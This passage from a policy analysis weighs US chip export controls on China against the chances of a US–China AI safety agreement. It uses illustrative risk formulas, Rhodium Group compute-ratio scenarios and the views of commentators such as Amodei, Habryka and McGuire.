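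Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay somewhat support the doubters. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict its access to chips and openly sought a wider American lead. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter by a freelance policy adviser in The Straits Times, adds that such language could also harden opinion in Western countries. It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat.

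Even so, Chinese officials resumed official AI talks with the United States that same month and agreed to the incident channel. Their anger at the essay didn't prevent agreements that required little of them. The analysts disagree about whether Chinese officials would accept limits on their best models, and no government has yet tested this by offering a deal.

### How much worse would it be if China led?

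The case for the controls is stronger if a Chinese lead would be much more dangerous than an American one. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Bauschard replies that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it. But Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies should be strong enough to deter an attack.

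Habryka's objection concerns alignment. He thinks most of the good arguments for beating China assume that it will be fairly easy to make AI do what people intend, which he considers very wrong. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the chance that the first superintelligence does what its makers intend, and let v be the value of such an AI in Chinese hands. An obedient American AI has a value of 1, and an AI that nobody controls has a value of 0. If s is the same in both countries, the benefit of an American win is

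benefit = s × (1 − v)

If v is 0.5 and s is 90%, the benefit is 0.45. If s is 10%, the benefit falls to 0.05, and raising an American developer's chance of success by five percentage points would be worth as much as ensuring that an American developer won. A person who expects alignment to fail should therefore care less about who wins and more about slowing everyone down.

The calculation assumes that both countries are equally careful. If American developers are somewhat more careful, as the *AI Safety Index* suggests, an American win would also raise s, which strengthens the case for the controls. The value of v is even harder to settle. Some supporters of the controls think a superintelligence serving the Chinese Communist Party would be about as bad as one that nobody controlled. Critics answer that China's leaders presumably want people to exist and mostly live good lives. A permanent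 dictatorship could itself be a global catastrophe, though probably a lesser one than extinction.

### Would China have become self-sufficient anyway?

If China was going to make its own advanced chips anyway, selling it American chips would add to its compute without keeping it dependent on them. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says some policymakers feel misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry, because Chinese companies obtained leading technology and copied it (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls think the restrictions have made China more self-reliant.

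The H200 episode fits both views, because Beijing turned most of the chips away, but only after years of American cutoffs.

The growth of China's chip production matters more the later superintelligence arrives, and hardly matters if it arrives in 2027. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how fast Chinese chip production grows. McGuire regards controls on chipmaking tools as the foundation of the policy. If those controls fail, the controls on finished chips will eventually matter much less.

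### Which danger matters most?

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing to superintelligence. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the technology. They regard the first two as versions of old problems between great powers and the third as new. They think the United States should put AI safety first, both at home and in cooperation with China.

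People who worry most about terrorists or other criminals have a fairly simple reason to support the controls, because the controls delay Chinese open-weight models that criminals could use. People who worry most about war over Taiwan have more reason to doubt the controls. For those who worry most about a seizure of power, the answer depends on who might seize it. One of the US government's advisers on the chip controls considers some of them justified, but warns that sweeping control over the world's compute could itself help create a permanent authoritarian society.

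Mowshowitz and alesziegler both fear that superintelligence would go badly, but they disagree about the chip controls. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Alesziegler can imagine the US government feeling secure enough to regulate American companies once they had defeated their Chinese rivals, but doubts that this would happen. They therefore disagree partly about whether the government would use a lead to make AI safer.

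Amodei has long argued that one can fear a race and still support the controls. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said he worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. Several formal models support his view, but in others a laggard gambles or a leader sees no need to bargain.

### How the answers combine

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs lead to different verdicts. All the numbers are illustrative. Let a be the chance that the United States and China reach an agreement that limits dangerous AI. If the risk of a catastrophe is A with an agreement and R in a race, the total is

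risk = a × A + (1 − a) × R

Suppose that without the controls the chance of an agreement is 20%, and that the risk is 5% under an agreement and 20% in a race. The total is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. The controls could change both the chance of an agreement and the risk in a race:

| Case | Chance of agreement | Risk in a race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20% | 20% | 17% |
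| Controls hurt diplomacy and help a little in a race | 15% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Controls hurt diplomacy and help more in a race | 15% | 18% | 16.05% |
| Controls help with both | 25% | 18% | 14.75% |

If the controls reduce the chance of an agreement to 15%, they have to lower the risk in a race by enough to make up for it. The break-even reduction is

reduction needed = (fall in a) × (R − A) ÷ (1 − new a) = 0.05 × 15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.9 points

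If the controls halve the chance of an agreement from 20% to 10%, they must reduce the risk in a race by about 1.7 percentage points to compensate. If they cut the chance from 2% to 1%, a reduction of 0.15 points is enough, which helps to explain why people who expect no agreement find the controls easy to support.

Alesziegler's view matches a case where the controls hardly change the risk in a race, because superintelligence would go badly whoever built it. If the controls reduced the chance of an agreement to 15% in that case, the total risk would rise to 17.75%. Salib and Goldstein hope for something like the last row, where pressure makes an agreement more likely.

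More pessimistic people don't necessarily need the controls to reduce the risk in a race by a much larger share. Suppose the risk is 80% in a race and 10% with an agreement, and the controls again cut the chance of an agreement from 20% to 15%. To offset this, the risk in a race would have to fall by about 4 points, or 5% of its original size, compared with 4.4% in the first example. The result depends most on how much the controls change the chance of an agreement, and the evidence on that is particularly thin.

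The formula also leaves out two ways the controls could raise risk. They could make a race more dangerous, for example by making war over Taiwan more likely. They would then be harmful unless they made an agreement sufficiently more likely. They could also make an agreement less effective, and so raise A, by driving China to produce chips that inspectors can't trace.

### Policies between a ban and free trade

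One compromise is to restrict chipmaking tools but sell China older chips. Washington has tried something like this since January 2026, when it began licensing H200s. The tool controls slow the growth of China's factories, while legal chip sales, unlike smuggling, leave records. McGuire sees no benefit in selling the chips, because American companies are short of compute and the sales could give China about as much compute as it makes in a year. His objection matters less while Beijing keeps most of the chips out, but that also means the sales have created little dependence on American chips and probably little goodwill.

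Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent chips under supervision. In one of Rhodium Group's two scenarios, Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington strictly limits remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies in each scenario.

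| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Scott Alexander's rule of thumb equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of 1 to 2 years. By that rule, strict enforcement of the controls would add about 3 to 6 months to the American lead in 2027. In 2030 it would add 6 to 13 months if Chinese chip output grew slowly, but only 3 to 5 if it grew quickly. China could reduce these gains by copying American models.

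One clear advantage of renting chips over selling them, as McGuire pointed out, is that a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a ban on chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect because the buyer still has the old chips. He still considers unrestricted renting a serious loophole, given how capable AI has become. Mallaby added that a cloud company can't cut off Chinese customers if they use front companies and it doesn't know who they are. Cutting off access also doesn't stop a customer from using a model that has already finished training, because the customer can copy its weights to China.

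In the worked example, the difference in risk between renting and strict controls could be small. If strict controls lower the risk in a race by 2 points but also lower the chance of an agreement to 15%, the total risk is 16.05%. If supervised renting lowers the risk in a race by 1 point and leaves the chance of an agreement at 20%, the total risk is 16.2%. Renting would be safer if it raised the chance of an agreement to just over 21%.

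The third compromise is to keep the controls but tell China what it could do to end them. Belfield's certification plan would do this. Salib and Goldstein would offer not to slow China down if it accepted limits that also applied to the United States. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if frontier models stopped needing enormous numbers of scarce chips.

Both supervised renting and conditional relief require better enforcement than Washington has managed so far. China has little reason to accept inspections or safety limits in return for chips that it can get through smugglers and front companies. Rhodium Group therefore thinks Washington must close those routes whether it wants to bargain with China or hold it back. Rhodium expects the government to end up between the two, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and influence keeps shifting among White House advisers.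 China would then continue to build its own chip industry, and Washington would have neither a firm lead nor a clear offer to make.
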